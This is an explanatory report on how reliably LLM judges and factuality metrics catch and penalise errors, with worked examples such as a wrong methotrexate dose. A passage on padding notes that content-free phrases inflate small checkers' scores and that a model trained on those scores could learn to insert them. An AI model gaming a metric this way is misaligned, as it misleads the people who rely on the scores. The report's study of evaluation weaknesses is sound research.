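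*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 2,458 criteria. Some applied to long research reports written by AI systems, and others to logs of AI systems working on software. Two groups of people labelled every criterion as met or not met, and the team settled disagreements between the groups. The table gives the judges' balanced accuracy, for which random guessing scores 50%.

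| Judge | Facts in reports | Numbers in reports | All report criteria | All software criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.8% | 93.8% | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.3% | 91.9% | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.2% | 51.3% | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human labellers | | | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the people, even though the reports averaged some 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But the judges were given criteria that specified what to check. If a criterion reads "gives July 4 as the date of the Declaration", the judge only has to find the date and compare it. The judges in the FBI study had to notice that the date might be wrong without such a criterion.

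In the remaining errors, judges were sometimes too lenient, accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and sometimes too strict, adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. GPT-5.4 was strict about software but tended to accept near-matches in research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient about software and strict about factual details in reports. On average, the errors of the three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on software, so a second judge from another company might catch many of the first one's mistakes.

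Judges still have trouble with harder criteria. In *RUBRICEVAL* (2026), Pan, Lin and colleagues tested whether judges could tell if a response had followed its instructions. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84% on the easier cases and 56% on the harder ones. On the harder cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 56%, GPT-5.1 scored 72% and Gemini 3 Pro 83%. The harder-case scores understate how well judges do on typical cases, because the team chose cases on which four other judges disagreed. Two more models supplied the labels, and people agreed with only 85% of a sample of the benchmark's labels. Most of the criteria also concern qualities such as format, tone and completeness, not facts.

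In this study, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on how it was used. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 63% on a mixed sample when it checked all the criteria at once without giving reasoning, and 82% when it checked them one at a time and gave its reasoning first. Results also varied by judge. With the cheaper, all-at-once method, GPT-4o rated 80% of the criteria as met in one model's responses, while GPT-5.1 rated 55% as met. The better method reduced the gap between the highest and lowest of the three judges' ratings from 25 points to 12.

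### Errors that are not on the list

A judge can check every criterion correctly and still give a wrong answer full marks. For example, if a medical rubric awards points for recommending paracetamol, advising rest and saying when to see a doctor, an answer that recommends a hundredfold overdose of paracetamol could meet all three criteria.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rubrics Fail* that LLM judges often miss small factual errors. They planted one error at a time in medical answers, without looking at the rubric, and scored each answer before and after. On three medical benchmarks, including OpenAI's HealthBench, the error often left the score unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

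A separate experiment in the paper shows that detecting hallucinations depends heavily on the rubric. The team scored 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated medical answers with very specific rubrics, in which 79% of the criteria concerned particular facts. On the hardest pairs, these rubrics distinguished correct answers from hallucinated ones with a paired AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When the team removed the fact-checking criteria, the AUROC fell to 0.66, and the share of pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. General criteria such as relevance and completeness did little to separate true answers from false ones.

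Adding criteria for known types of error helped judges catch more errors, and so did checking answers against retrieved documents. But both methods also flagged some of the original answers, and nobody can write a criterion for every mistake a model might make.

### Which errors newer judges still miss

Other recent experiments give a better idea of which errors are hard to detect. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in the logs of AI agents doing tasks in a simulated hospital records system. Six open-weight judges rated the faulty logs, the correct originals and versions with harmless edits. When the judges had access to the patient records and instructions to check each step, they performed well, wrongly flagging only 7% of the correct logs. If an error left the agent's final answer unchanged, such as a skipped laboratory test, they flagged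 the faulty log 81 percentage points more often than the correct one. The gap was 68 points for errors that changed the final answer.

The hardest errors to detect were misreported values, where the agent gave a figure that contradicted the record. These closely resemble a wrong date in an otherwise correct answer. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning reduced their ability to detect such errors by 18 points. MedGemma, which is medically trained, did worse than the general-purpose model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

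Swapped terms are a similar problem. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific text, found that models were much better at locating a negated claim than a claim with a swapped technical term. A negation often visibly contradicts the rest of the text, while a plausible substitute may not. *C2-Faith* (2026), which planted errors in step-by-step reasoning, similarly found that most of the few errors missed by all three of its judges were plausible changes of wording that left no obvious contradiction in the symbols.

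In that study, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, but it also flagged 29.6% of the undamaged reasoning. Once the team accounted for these false alarms, OpenAI's o4-mini was the better judge.

Judges are worse at detecting missing information than false information. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges found most of the false findings that researchers had inserted into reports, but undercounted missing findings when there was more than one. Ghafouri cites a study in which judges detected added or altered content in AI-written clinical notes but were close to chance at detecting omissions.

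Judges therefore miss fewer errors than they did in 2024, but the improvement is uneven. It is clearest when the judge is told what to check and given the evidence. GPT-5.5, for example, detected outdated citations almost perfectly. Misreported values, swapped names and omissions remain difficult to detect. The size of the improvement is unknown for wrong details the judge was not told to check, because these studies' tasks and scoring differ too much from FBI's to give a comparable miss rate. Many of the studies, including the one by Gharsallah and colleagues, also used open-weight or older judges.

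### Evidence that judges are accurate

Other studies are much more favourable to LLM judges, partly because they compare the judges with weaker tools. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had three people label 200 short answers to real Google questions as right or wrong. Agreement with these labels was 0.723 for GPT-4o-mini as a judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

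The sample exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the team deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed. But the gap matters in practice, because researchers often use ROUGE to decide which answers count as hallucinations when they test detectors. One simple detector, based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, had an AUROC of 0.85 with labels from ROUGE, but only 0.58, not far above chance, with labels from the LLM judge.

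Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*, compared GPT-4 with several specialised detectors on five sets of dialogues and answers. GPT-4 had the best average, at 0.74, and a combination of methods came second with 0.72. GPT-4's lead is uncertain because the study scored it with weighted F1 but scored the combination with the area under the precision-recall curve. GPT-4 was best on only two of the five sets, and on one question-answering set it scored 0.66, while the question-based metric Q² scored 0.82. Chance is about 0.5 on both measures, so even the best average was only about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

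Newer judges can agree almost completely when they only have to mark answers right or wrong. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 marked the same 1,111 answers to science questions and disagreed about one. The choice between them therefore hardly affected the results, although both could have made the same mistakes.

### Evidence that judges are too strict

Some LLM judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and people then marked them independently. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers, or 15% of the correct ones. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all the answers, or 3% of the incorrect ones. It tended to reject answers that were accurate but not specific enough.

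Some LLM judges are also strict when marking essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies in which LLM graders gave lower scores than people did and deducted points for minor errors that people discounted. Only the deductions are direct evidence of over-penalising, because a judge that gives low scores overall can still deduct the right amount for an error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, found that differences in strictness matter to anyone who uses the scores themselves, but could not show that they change which judges agree best with human graders.

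*RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots can remember facts from long conversations, using two judges that compare each answer with a reference. It found that one judge was strict and the other lenient. A linguist examined the cases where the judges disagreed with human verdicts. POLLUX, which judged the Russian version, made errors on 5.0% of the 1,543 questions, and DeepSeek-R1, which judged the English version, made errors on 6.2%.

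Of these errors, among those that affected whether an answer counted as correct, 64% of POLLUX's were too strict and 77% of DeepSeek-R1's were too lenient. POLLUX often marked complete answers as incomplete. DeepSeek-R1 marked 21 wrong answers as correct and another 11 as correct with unnecessary detail. In 21 cases, POLLUX gave mostly plausible reasoning but a verdict that did not follow from it, much like the judges in the FBI study that identified an error without changing the score. The two judges worked in different languages, so the difference between them could come from the models, the languages or both.

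LLM judges can also be lenient about serious errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges were good at accepting correct outputs but poor at rejecting incorrect ones, and that ordinary majority voting did not fix this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an LLM marked answers to a Polish legal qualification exam and occasionally rated fatally flawed answers as close to a pass.

### How these findings fit together

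A judge can be the best tool available and still miss most small errors. In the Korean study, when people had rated one answer above 3 out of 5 and another no higher than 2, GPT-4o chose the better answer 88% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89%. The same two judges found only one word-level error between them. Answers rated that far apart usually differ in many ways, and a judge can choose correctly by noticing only some of them, whereas to catch a word-level error it has to notice the one wrong word.

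Most of the favourable studies also test whole answers. If someone asks when the Declaration of Independence was adopted and a model replies "August 5", the whole answer is wrong, and a judge with a reference can hardly miss it. The judge may never check the same date in a long, otherwise correct answer about who ruled the colonies.

A judge can also be strict about missing details but lenient about false ones. The legal judge objected to overly vague answers, and POLLUX to answers that seemed incomplete. Such a judge might take two points off an answer for leaving out the year and none for giving the wrong day. Its average score could then match the average human score even though it under-penalises false details.

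Whether a judge looks strict or lenient depends on the answers it marks as well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two probabilities: q₁, that it accepts a correct answer, and q₀, that it rejects an incorrect one. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the accuracy that the judge reports will on average be

E[p̂] = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The accuracy that a judge reports includes both the correct answers it accepts and the incorrect answers it lets through. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones will report 60% accuracy for a model that is right half the time, which is too high. For a model that is right 95% of the time, it will report 87%, which is too low. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true accuracy of 75%.

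This helps explain why two teams may disagree about whether a judge is lenient or strict. It also means a judge can understate a strong model's accuracy while accepting 30% of its wrong answers.

The formula treats q₀ as a fixed property of the judge, but the Korean results suggest that it depends heavily on the size of the error. GPT-4o found four of the seven altered paragraphs and one of the 34 altered words. Researchers who estimate q₀ from badly wrong answers will therefore expect the judge to catch far more small errors than it does. The gap matters most for strong models if more of their remaining errors are small, which seems likely. To correct a judge's results for such a model, researchers need a calibration set with errors like the model's own.

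## How errors are turned into a score

A judge that grades the whole text chooses how many points to deduct for an error it notices, usually with little guidance. Other systems calculate the score by applying a fixed rule to a list of separate verdicts. The same error can therefore go unpenalised under one method and make the whole answer fail under another.

### One wrong dose under four rules

Suppose a patient asks how to take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, and a chatbot gives a fluent answer that makes 20 claims. Nineteen are correct, but the other gives the dose as 10 mg once a day instead of once a week. That is seven times the right dose, and patients have died from this mistake. A second version gets the dose right but makes a harmless error, giving 1986 as the year US regulators approved the drug for arthritis, which is two years too early.

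| Scoring rule | Wrong approval year | Daily dose instead of weekly |
|---|---|---|
| One grade out of 10 for the whole text | loses 0 or 1 point | may also lose only 0 or 1 point |
| Share of correct claims | 95% | 95% |
| Weighted error list (minor = 1, major = 5) | loses 1 point | loses 5 points |
| Pass only if every claim is correct | fails | fails |

The whole-text grade depends on the judge. One may recognise the danger and give the answer a very low grade, while another may notice the error but take off one point or none, much as some judges in the FBI study did.

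Both answers have the same share of correct claims. Suppose a pharmacist would give a fully correct answer 10 out of 10, the version with the wrong year 9.5 and the version with the wrong dose 1. On that scale, the claim share deducts half a point for either error. This matches the pharmacist's deduction for the wrong year, so U is zero, but it is 8.5 points too little for the wrong dose.

The weighted list distinguishes the two errors if the evaluator labels the wrong dose as major and the wrong year as minor. The pass-or-fail gate rejects both the dangerous answer and the harmless one.

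### How a whole-text grade falls

A single grade for the whole text is not necessarily lenient. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, a study at the travel company Expedia, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) had LLM judges grade how faithful a text was to its source, with 5 meaning highly faithful. They took 51 five-sentence summaries of customer-support conversations and replaced one to five sentences in each with subtly altered ones.

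Some of the altered sentences contradicted the source, for instance by changing the price of a booking from 1,078.84 to 899.50 Canadian dollars. Others kept the original fact and added something the source did not contain, such as a remark that the price was roughly that of a new iPhone 14. GPT-4 gave these average grades:

| Sentences altered | Contradictions | Unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|
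| None | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 1 of 5 | 3.23 | 4.13 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| All 5 | 1.06 | 1.29 |

If the grade fell evenly from 5 to 1, each altered sentence would lower it by 0.8 points. The first contradiction lowered it by 1.67, about twice as much, so GPT-4 was not lenient here. But without human grades for comparison, we can't tell whether the deduction was the right size. Each altered sentence was also a fifth of the text, a much larger share than one bad claim in twenty.

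GPT-4 lowered its score about as much for two unsupported additions as for one contradiction. This was partly because the rubric allowed a grade of 3 for unverifiable information that did not spoil the text for the reader. An addition also leaves the original fact intact, so half the sentence is still right.

HHEM, a small model that checks whether one text supports another, under-penalised unsupported additions much more. Rescaled to run from 1 to 5, its average score fell from 4.25 to 1.55 when all five sentences of a summary contained contradictions, but only to 3.27 when all five contained additions. After the team trained it on examples of unsupported additions, it gave the summaries with five additions 1.08.

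The judges normally had to explain their grades. When asked for the grade alone, GPT-4 graded more leniently. Its average rose from 1.06 to 1.57 for summaries with five contradictions, and from 1.29 to 2.16 for those with five additions. Llama 3.1 70B gave the fully contradicted summaries 1.12 with or without an explanation, while Claude 3 Haiku was stricter without one, and its score for them fell from 4.65 to 3.67. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and current judges may behave differently.

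### Scoring claim by claim

In claim-level scoring, the judge decides only whether each claim is supported, and a formula calculates the score, so the judge cannot choose how much to deduct for an error. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed an influential version for biographies written by chatbots. They wanted a finer measure than an all-or-nothing verdict, which would give zero both to a biography that is two-thirds correct and to one that is a tenth correct. Even single sentences were often too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

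First, a language model rewrites the text as a list of atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 each.

The second step is to check whether the source entails each fact, meaning it gives enough information to conclude that the fact is true. The automated version of FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to judge whether they support each fact.

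The third step is to combine the verdicts. If A is the list of atomic facts in a text y, and C is the source, the score is the supported share:

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

In the methotrexate example this is 19/20, or 95%. When people checked the facts, ChatGPT's biographies averaged 58%, and those from Perplexity AI, which searches the web, averaged 71%. The automated version estimated such averages to within two percentage points, although it still misjudged some individual facts.

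This formula measures precision, the share of the text's claims that are correct, and doesn't penalise omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely true but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can also raise its precision by writing less or by refusing to answer.

One remedy is to split a reference answer into claims as well. Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, a metric in a software library for testing LLM applications, counts the claims that the two texts share (TP), the claims found only in the response (FP) and the claims found only in the reference (FN). It then calculates

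precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the response says only that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, while the reference also gives its height. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1, the default, is 0.67, so a user who chooses precision instead will see a perfect score.

F1 can also compare a wrong dose with a missing one. If the reference for the methotrexate question contains 20 claims, the answer with the daily dose matches 19 of them. The wrong dose counts once as an extra claim and once as a missing one, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. An answer that omits the dose has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.97. F1 sensibly ranks the omission higher, but only by about 0.02, even though the wrong dose could kill the patient and the omission only sends them back to the pharmacist.

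### The size of a claim

Splitting a short biography into atomic facts can lead to 130 to 205 separate checks if the system compares each fact with five documents. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model that checks whole sentences instead. The model reads a document and a sentence and returns a number. By default, the sentence counts as supported if that number is above 0.5. If there are several documents, one that supports the sentence is enough.

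To teach MiniCheck to check every fact in a sentence, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents that supported a claim, then write new versions with one necessary piece of information missing. The best MiniCheck model was about as accurate as GPT-4 on a collection of ten datasets, at one four-hundredth of the cost, and it did not need to split sentences into atomic facts.

However, the penalty for a detected error depends on the unit the evaluator counts. If the methotrexate answer makes its 20 claims in five sentences, marking the dose as wrong lowers the score by 5 percentage points when the evaluator counts claims and by 20 when it counts sentences.

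Ragas lets users choose how finely to split a sentence into claims. Its documentation shows how one sentence about Albert Einstein can become either a single claim or three, covering who he was, his theory of relativity and his contribution to quantum mechanics. If the part about quantum mechanics were wrong, the sentence would score zero as a single claim and 67% as three. Two teams that use the same metric with different settings can therefore report very different results for the same text.

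Another setting controls how much detail the claims preserve. At low coverage, a sentence describing Marie Curie as "a Polish and naturalized-French physicist and chemist" is reduced to the claims that she was a physicist and that she researched radioactivity. If the sentence had called her a naturalised Belgian, the claims would omit the error and it would never be checked. Low coverage is suitable for comparing the main points of two texts, but not for finding subtle hallucinations.

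### What a claim count misses

In the study by Gharsallah and colleagues, claim-based pipelines tracked the number of planted errors more closely than LLM judges did, but an error count doesn't measure severity. Min and colleagues state that their formula gives every fact equal importance, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, does the same. This is a reasonable default for biographies, because nobody knows in advance which detail a reader will need. For example, one error that Min and colleagues list calls a baseball player Pitcher of the Year instead of Pitcher of the Week, which matters to a sports journalist but to few other readers. Equal weights are harder to defend in medical advice, where the important claims are much easier to identify.

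Equal weights also mean that each error lowers the score less in a longer text. GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's 37, so one false fact lowered GPT-4's score by about 1.6 percentage points and ChatGPT's by 2.7. If the methotrexate answer gained 20 more true claims about the history of the drug, its score would rise from 95% to 97.5% even though the dose would still be wrong.

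Specialised metrics can reward this kind of padding too. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) added random sentences copied from the source document to summaries that contained errors. Most of the metrics tested gave the padded summaries disproportionately higher scores. In many cases the gain was at least as large as the gain from correcting the error.

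Phrases with no content can raise a score. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries and chose "the document discusses". Adding it or a similar phrase to a summary raised its scores on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by about 0.1 to 0.15 on average, roughly as much as correcting the facts did. Replacing the whole summary with such a phrase raised the scores by over 0.2.

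Ramprasad and Wallace picked out the most striking individual cases for effect. Adding the phrase raised MiniCheck's score for a claim about the "structural memory" of water from 0.005 to 0.49, just short of the usual cut-off for a supported claim. It raised AlignScore's score for a claim about the release of the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76.

GPT-4o-mini, when prompted to grade consistency directly, hardly reacted to the phrases. The weakness therefore seems to belong to small trained checkers and not to claim-level scoring in general, so a pipeline that uses an LLM for the checking step may avoid it. Nobody would add such a phrase to an honest summary, but a model trained to maximise one of these scores could learn to add them.

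### What splitting loses

A claim can also change meaning when a system extracts it from a text. "If your kidneys are healthy, take 10 mg once a week" may become "Take 10 mg once a week", which is wrong for some patients. A sentence saying that a patient stopped taking methotrexate because of a rash may become two claims, that the patient stopped taking it and that the patient had a rash. Both could be true even if the rash was not the reason.

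*MiniCheck* assumes that each sentence can be understood on its own, but acknowledges that many can't, including most that begin with a pronoun. A system can first rewrite these sentences, for example by replacing "she" with "Mary I". This restores the subject, but may not restore a condition or cause given elsewhere in the text.

Lost context can make an evaluator too strict as well as too lenient. Jing and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 1,393 individual sentences from summaries they treated as correct, and it gave 6.8% of them the lowest possible grade, mainly because a single sentence looked incomplete. For example, GPT-4 marked down a sentence saying the customer needed no further help because it did not capture the essence of the conversation, which the other sentences of the summary would have done.

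### Weighing errors by severity

Translation researchers have a well-established method for weighting some errors more heavily than others, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A person marks the wrong words in a translation and gives each error a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy (including mistranslations and omissions), fluency (including grammar and punctuation), terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats.

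The severity, and occasionally the category, determines the weight. Under the weights that Freitag and colleagues at Google introduced in 2021, a major error costs 5 points and a minor one costs 1. Minor punctuation errors cost only 0.1, and a passage so bad that it no longer counts as a translation costs 25. The penalty for a text is the sum:

penalty = 25 × (non-translations) + 5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors) + 0.1 × (minor punctuation errors)

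A weighted list doesn't have the padding problem, because adding correct sentences does not cancel a penalty. Dividing the penalty by the length of the text brings the problem back. The weights are a convention that counts one major error as five minor ones. That may be sensible for a news article, but in the methotrexate example it would score a potentially fatal overdose the same as five wrong dates. Medical grading needs a much larger weight for dangerous errors, or a separate rule that fails the answer outright.

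Two severity categories may also be too few. Wang's ERRORQUAKE scale has nine, each with a description for the judges to follow.

| Score | Type of error | Example or test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A complete and accurate answer |
| 0.5 | Trivial imprecision | A date off by one where it does not matter |
| 1 | Minor imprecision | A wrong middle name |
| 1.5 | Moderate imprecision | Could lead a reader to a modestly wrong conclusion |
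| 2 | Moderate error | The wrong year for a major event |
| 2.5 | Substantial error | A false claim central to the question, or several false claims |
| 3 | Major error | A legal answer built around the wrong law |
| 3.5 | Minor fabrication | A confident invention confined to one part of the answer |
| 4 | Major fabrication | An invented court case |

Accounting for severity can reverse a comparison between two models. In one set of Wang's results, Gemma-3-4B erred on 39% of questions and Qwen3-Next-80B on 59%, so Gemma looks better on a simple count. But Gemma made errors of severity 3 or higher at a rate of about 63,000 per million questions, compared with about 3,300 for Qwen. LLM judges assigned these severities, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading noise alone is unlikely to explain a nineteenfold gap.

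Wang's scale mostly measures how wrong an answer is and how much of it is invented, not how much harm it could do. The answer that gives a daily dose of methotrexate makes one false claim central to the question, which suggests a score of 2.5. An answer describing a novel that doesn't exist would score 4, though it would probably hurt nobody. A hospital using the scale would need to rewrite the score descriptions to account for harm.

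In a pilot study, a human rater could reliably distinguish only six of the nine severity levels. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the ranking of models by b, which measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original ranking. The original ranking therefore depends heavily on half-point differences that people find hard to judge.

### How well judges rate severity

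*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges apply a severity scale correctly, using 600 Russian translations of English passages. Professional linguists marked the errors and rated each from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counted as major. LLM judges then did the same task with brief instructions and two worked examples.

The team first counted a major error as found if the judge marked any of the same words, whatever severity it assigned. They then counted only cases where the judge rated the error at least 3, which is one level below major.

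| Evaluator | Major errors found | Found and rated 3 or higher | Share of found errors rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 61.3% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 56.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8% | 56.8% | 16% |
| Human expert | 65.3% | 54.0% | 17% |

The last column is derived from the other two. The LLM judges rated between a sixth and a fifth of the major errors they found as severity 1 or 2. The human figures, which compare one additional expert with two others, show the same pattern, so human experts underrate major errors too. All three LLM judges also found more of the major errors than the additional expert did.

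These figures do not prove that any of the evaluators is too lenient overall. The test starts with errors that one expert rated 4 or 5, and a second opinion on an unusually high rating tends to be lower. A test that started with the judge's highest ratings might make the experts look lenient instead.

A fairer comparison uses all the errors that each evaluator marked. Popov and colleagues report the average number per translation at each level of severity, and they treat levels 2 and 3 as minor errors in MQM and levels 4 and 5 as major ones. With 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, this gives a rough average deduction:

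| Evaluator | Minor errors | Major errors | Points deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.27 | 1.01 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.32 | 0.77 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.30 | 1.09 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.02 | 1.55 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.84 | 6.12 | 36.4 |

On average, Claude and Gemini deducted slightly less than the expert, GPT-5.4 deducted somewhat more, and DeepSeek-V3.2 deducted almost four times as much. This is good evidence that the leading judges are not generally lenient about translations when they have to list and rate the errors. It is weaker evidence about how they treat any single error, since a judge can miss a major error and still reach the right total by marking several others that the experts did not. Only about half of the three leading judges' annotations matched an expert's, but the experts matched one another even less often (44%), so much of the disagreement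 reflects how subjective the task is.

The judges in ERRORQUAKE, by contrast, were often too severe. An audit by Wang found that they mistook caveats around some correct answers for uncertainty. They also penalised answers for using a different word from the reference, such as "emperor" for "king", leaving out a minor qualification, or rounding a number differently.

In a pilot of 100 answers, the judges flagged every answer that a human rated severely wrong, but the human agreed with only 18% to 33% of the flags, depending on the cut-off. The pilot covered three models and used one rater, so these percentages are imprecise. The judges had a reference answer, which probably helped them detect real errors but also gave them more wording to flag.

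### Pass-or-fail gates

Mistakes about severity matter most when the score has a cut-off. A rule that fails an answer for any false claim avoids this problem because it doesn't use severity, but it fails longer answers more often. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, an answer with n claims passes with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% for 20 claims and 55% for 60. On average, 99% of the claims are correct in both cases.

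A gate that fails an answer only for major errors treats long answers more fairly, but it depends on accurate severity labels. In the translation study, a judge used as this kind of gate would have let through at least a sixth of the major errors it found, because it rated them 1 or 2, as well as those it rated 3. Popov and colleagues warn that automatic gates need separate calibration for this reason.

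Developers can also combine the rules. For the methotrexate question, they could require the dose, the schedule and the main warnings to be correct, and use the share of correct claims for everything else. An answer that gave the daily dose would then fail, while one that only got the approval year wrong would lose very little of its score. But like any rubric, the list of required claims would not cover dangerous errors that nobody anticipated, such as a false claim that methotrexate is safe to combine with another drug.

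## Whether fluent wording raises the grade of wrong text

Many researchers suspect that good writing makes judges lenient about errors. There are three explanations for how this might happen, and authors often fail to separate them. For instance, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn in a single paragraph of *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* both that LLM judges may give high scores to polished but inaccurate answers and that these judges favour text familiar to the model.

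A judge may give a style bonus, grading content higher because the text is clear, grammatical or detailed. If it does, the Independence Day answer with the wrong date should score lower when rewritten as "Independence Day it is federal holiday, mark when Declaration adopt on August 5", even though both versions make the same claims.

A judge may give higher grades to text that its own model rates as probable, rather than to fluent text as such. LLMs write by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and fluent text usually has a high probability, so the two preferences would often look the same. But if the preference is for probable text, judges built on different models could favour different answers, and well-written text in an unusual style would gain nothing.

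Alternatively, the wording may have no effect, and the judge may accept the wrong date only because it lacks the right one. It would then accept the wrong date in clumsy English too, and supplying the right date would solve the problem.

### An experiment that separates them

Researchers can test these explanations by writing each answer in four versions: correct and polished, wrong and polished, correct and clumsy, and wrong and clumsy. Suppose a competent grader would take two points off for the error. The scores below are invented to illustrate each possibility.

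| | Correct, polished | Wrong, polished | Correct, clumsy | Wrong, clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge catches the error and ignores wording | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Polish adds to the grade | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Polish hides the error | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Judge does not know the fact | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the second row, the judge prefers a polished wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. But it still deducts two points for the error in both styles, so it does not under-penalise the error. The bonus cancels out when the correct and wrong texts are equally well written. For fluency to cause under-penalising, the deduction must be smaller in polished text, as in the third row. The difference is

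I = [E(correct, clumsy) − E(wrong, clumsy)] − [E(correct, polished) − E(wrong, polished)]

where E is the judge's score. I is 0 in the second row and 1.5 in the third.

Comparing these four versions can't separate the effect of style from the effect of probability, because polished text is usually more probable too. Researchers also need to measure the probability the judge's model assigns to each version.

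### How much style adds

Wu and Aji (2023) used a design close to this one in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, covering six types of answer with one of each type at about 100 words and one at about 50, and then edited the answers by hand. GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared every pair in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 experts judged 200 of them.

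Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The table shows the ratings of the 100-word answers. In the last column, GPT-4 compared the answers on accuracy alone.

| Answer | Experts | Claude-1 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
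| Correct | 1162 | 1320 | 1482 | 1200 |
| One minor factual error | 1137 | 1265 | 1415 | 1120 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1024 | 1182 | 1206 | 993 |
| Several major factual errors | 892 | 979 | 861 | 794 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1138 | 1126 | 1213 | 1139 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1108 | 904 | 771 | 1018 |

Both judges rated answers with major factual errors above correct answers with bad grammar. One of the wrong answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. GPT-4 rated the wrong answers 90 points higher, which means it would choose them over the ungrammatical ones about 63% of the time. The experts strongly preferred the ungrammatical answers.

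This result comes mainly from GPT-4's harshness about grammar rather than leniency about errors. Across all twelve versions, GPT-4's ratings spanned 900 points and the experts' spanned 330. Bad grammar lowered GPT-4's rating by 79% of its range and the experts' by 16% of theirs. One minor factual error lowered them by 7% and 8%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the experts saw so few pairs, but it gives no sign that GPT-4 under-penalised the minor error.

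Asking about accuracy alone mostly corrected the ranking. GPT-4 still rated the ungrammatical but factually correct answers (1018) below those with one minor factual error (1120), so bad wording seems to have lowered the accuracy grade too.

Wu and Aji had no answers that were both wrong and clumsily worded, so their data can't show whether fluent wording hides errors. They did test every level of factual error in both long and short answers. One minor error lowered GPT-4's rating by 67 points in a long answer and 108 in a short one, which fits the idea that length hides errors. But several minor errors lowered it by 276 points in a long answer and 245 in a short one, and several major errors lowered it by 621 and 386. Length raised the ratings by 151 to 427 points but did not consistently reduce the penalty for errors.

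Part of that bonus came from the prompt, which asked the judges to consider the level of detail. GPT-4 also sometimes pointed out the factual errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one, so failure to notice the errors can't explain those choices.

*RM-Bench* (2024) includes correct and incorrect responses in every style it tests, but it evaluates reward models instead of LLM judges. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), it has about 1,330 prompts, each with three correct and three incorrect responses. Each set of three has one concise response, one detailed response, and one detailed response with formatting such as headings and lists. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the hard part of the test uses the pairs in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

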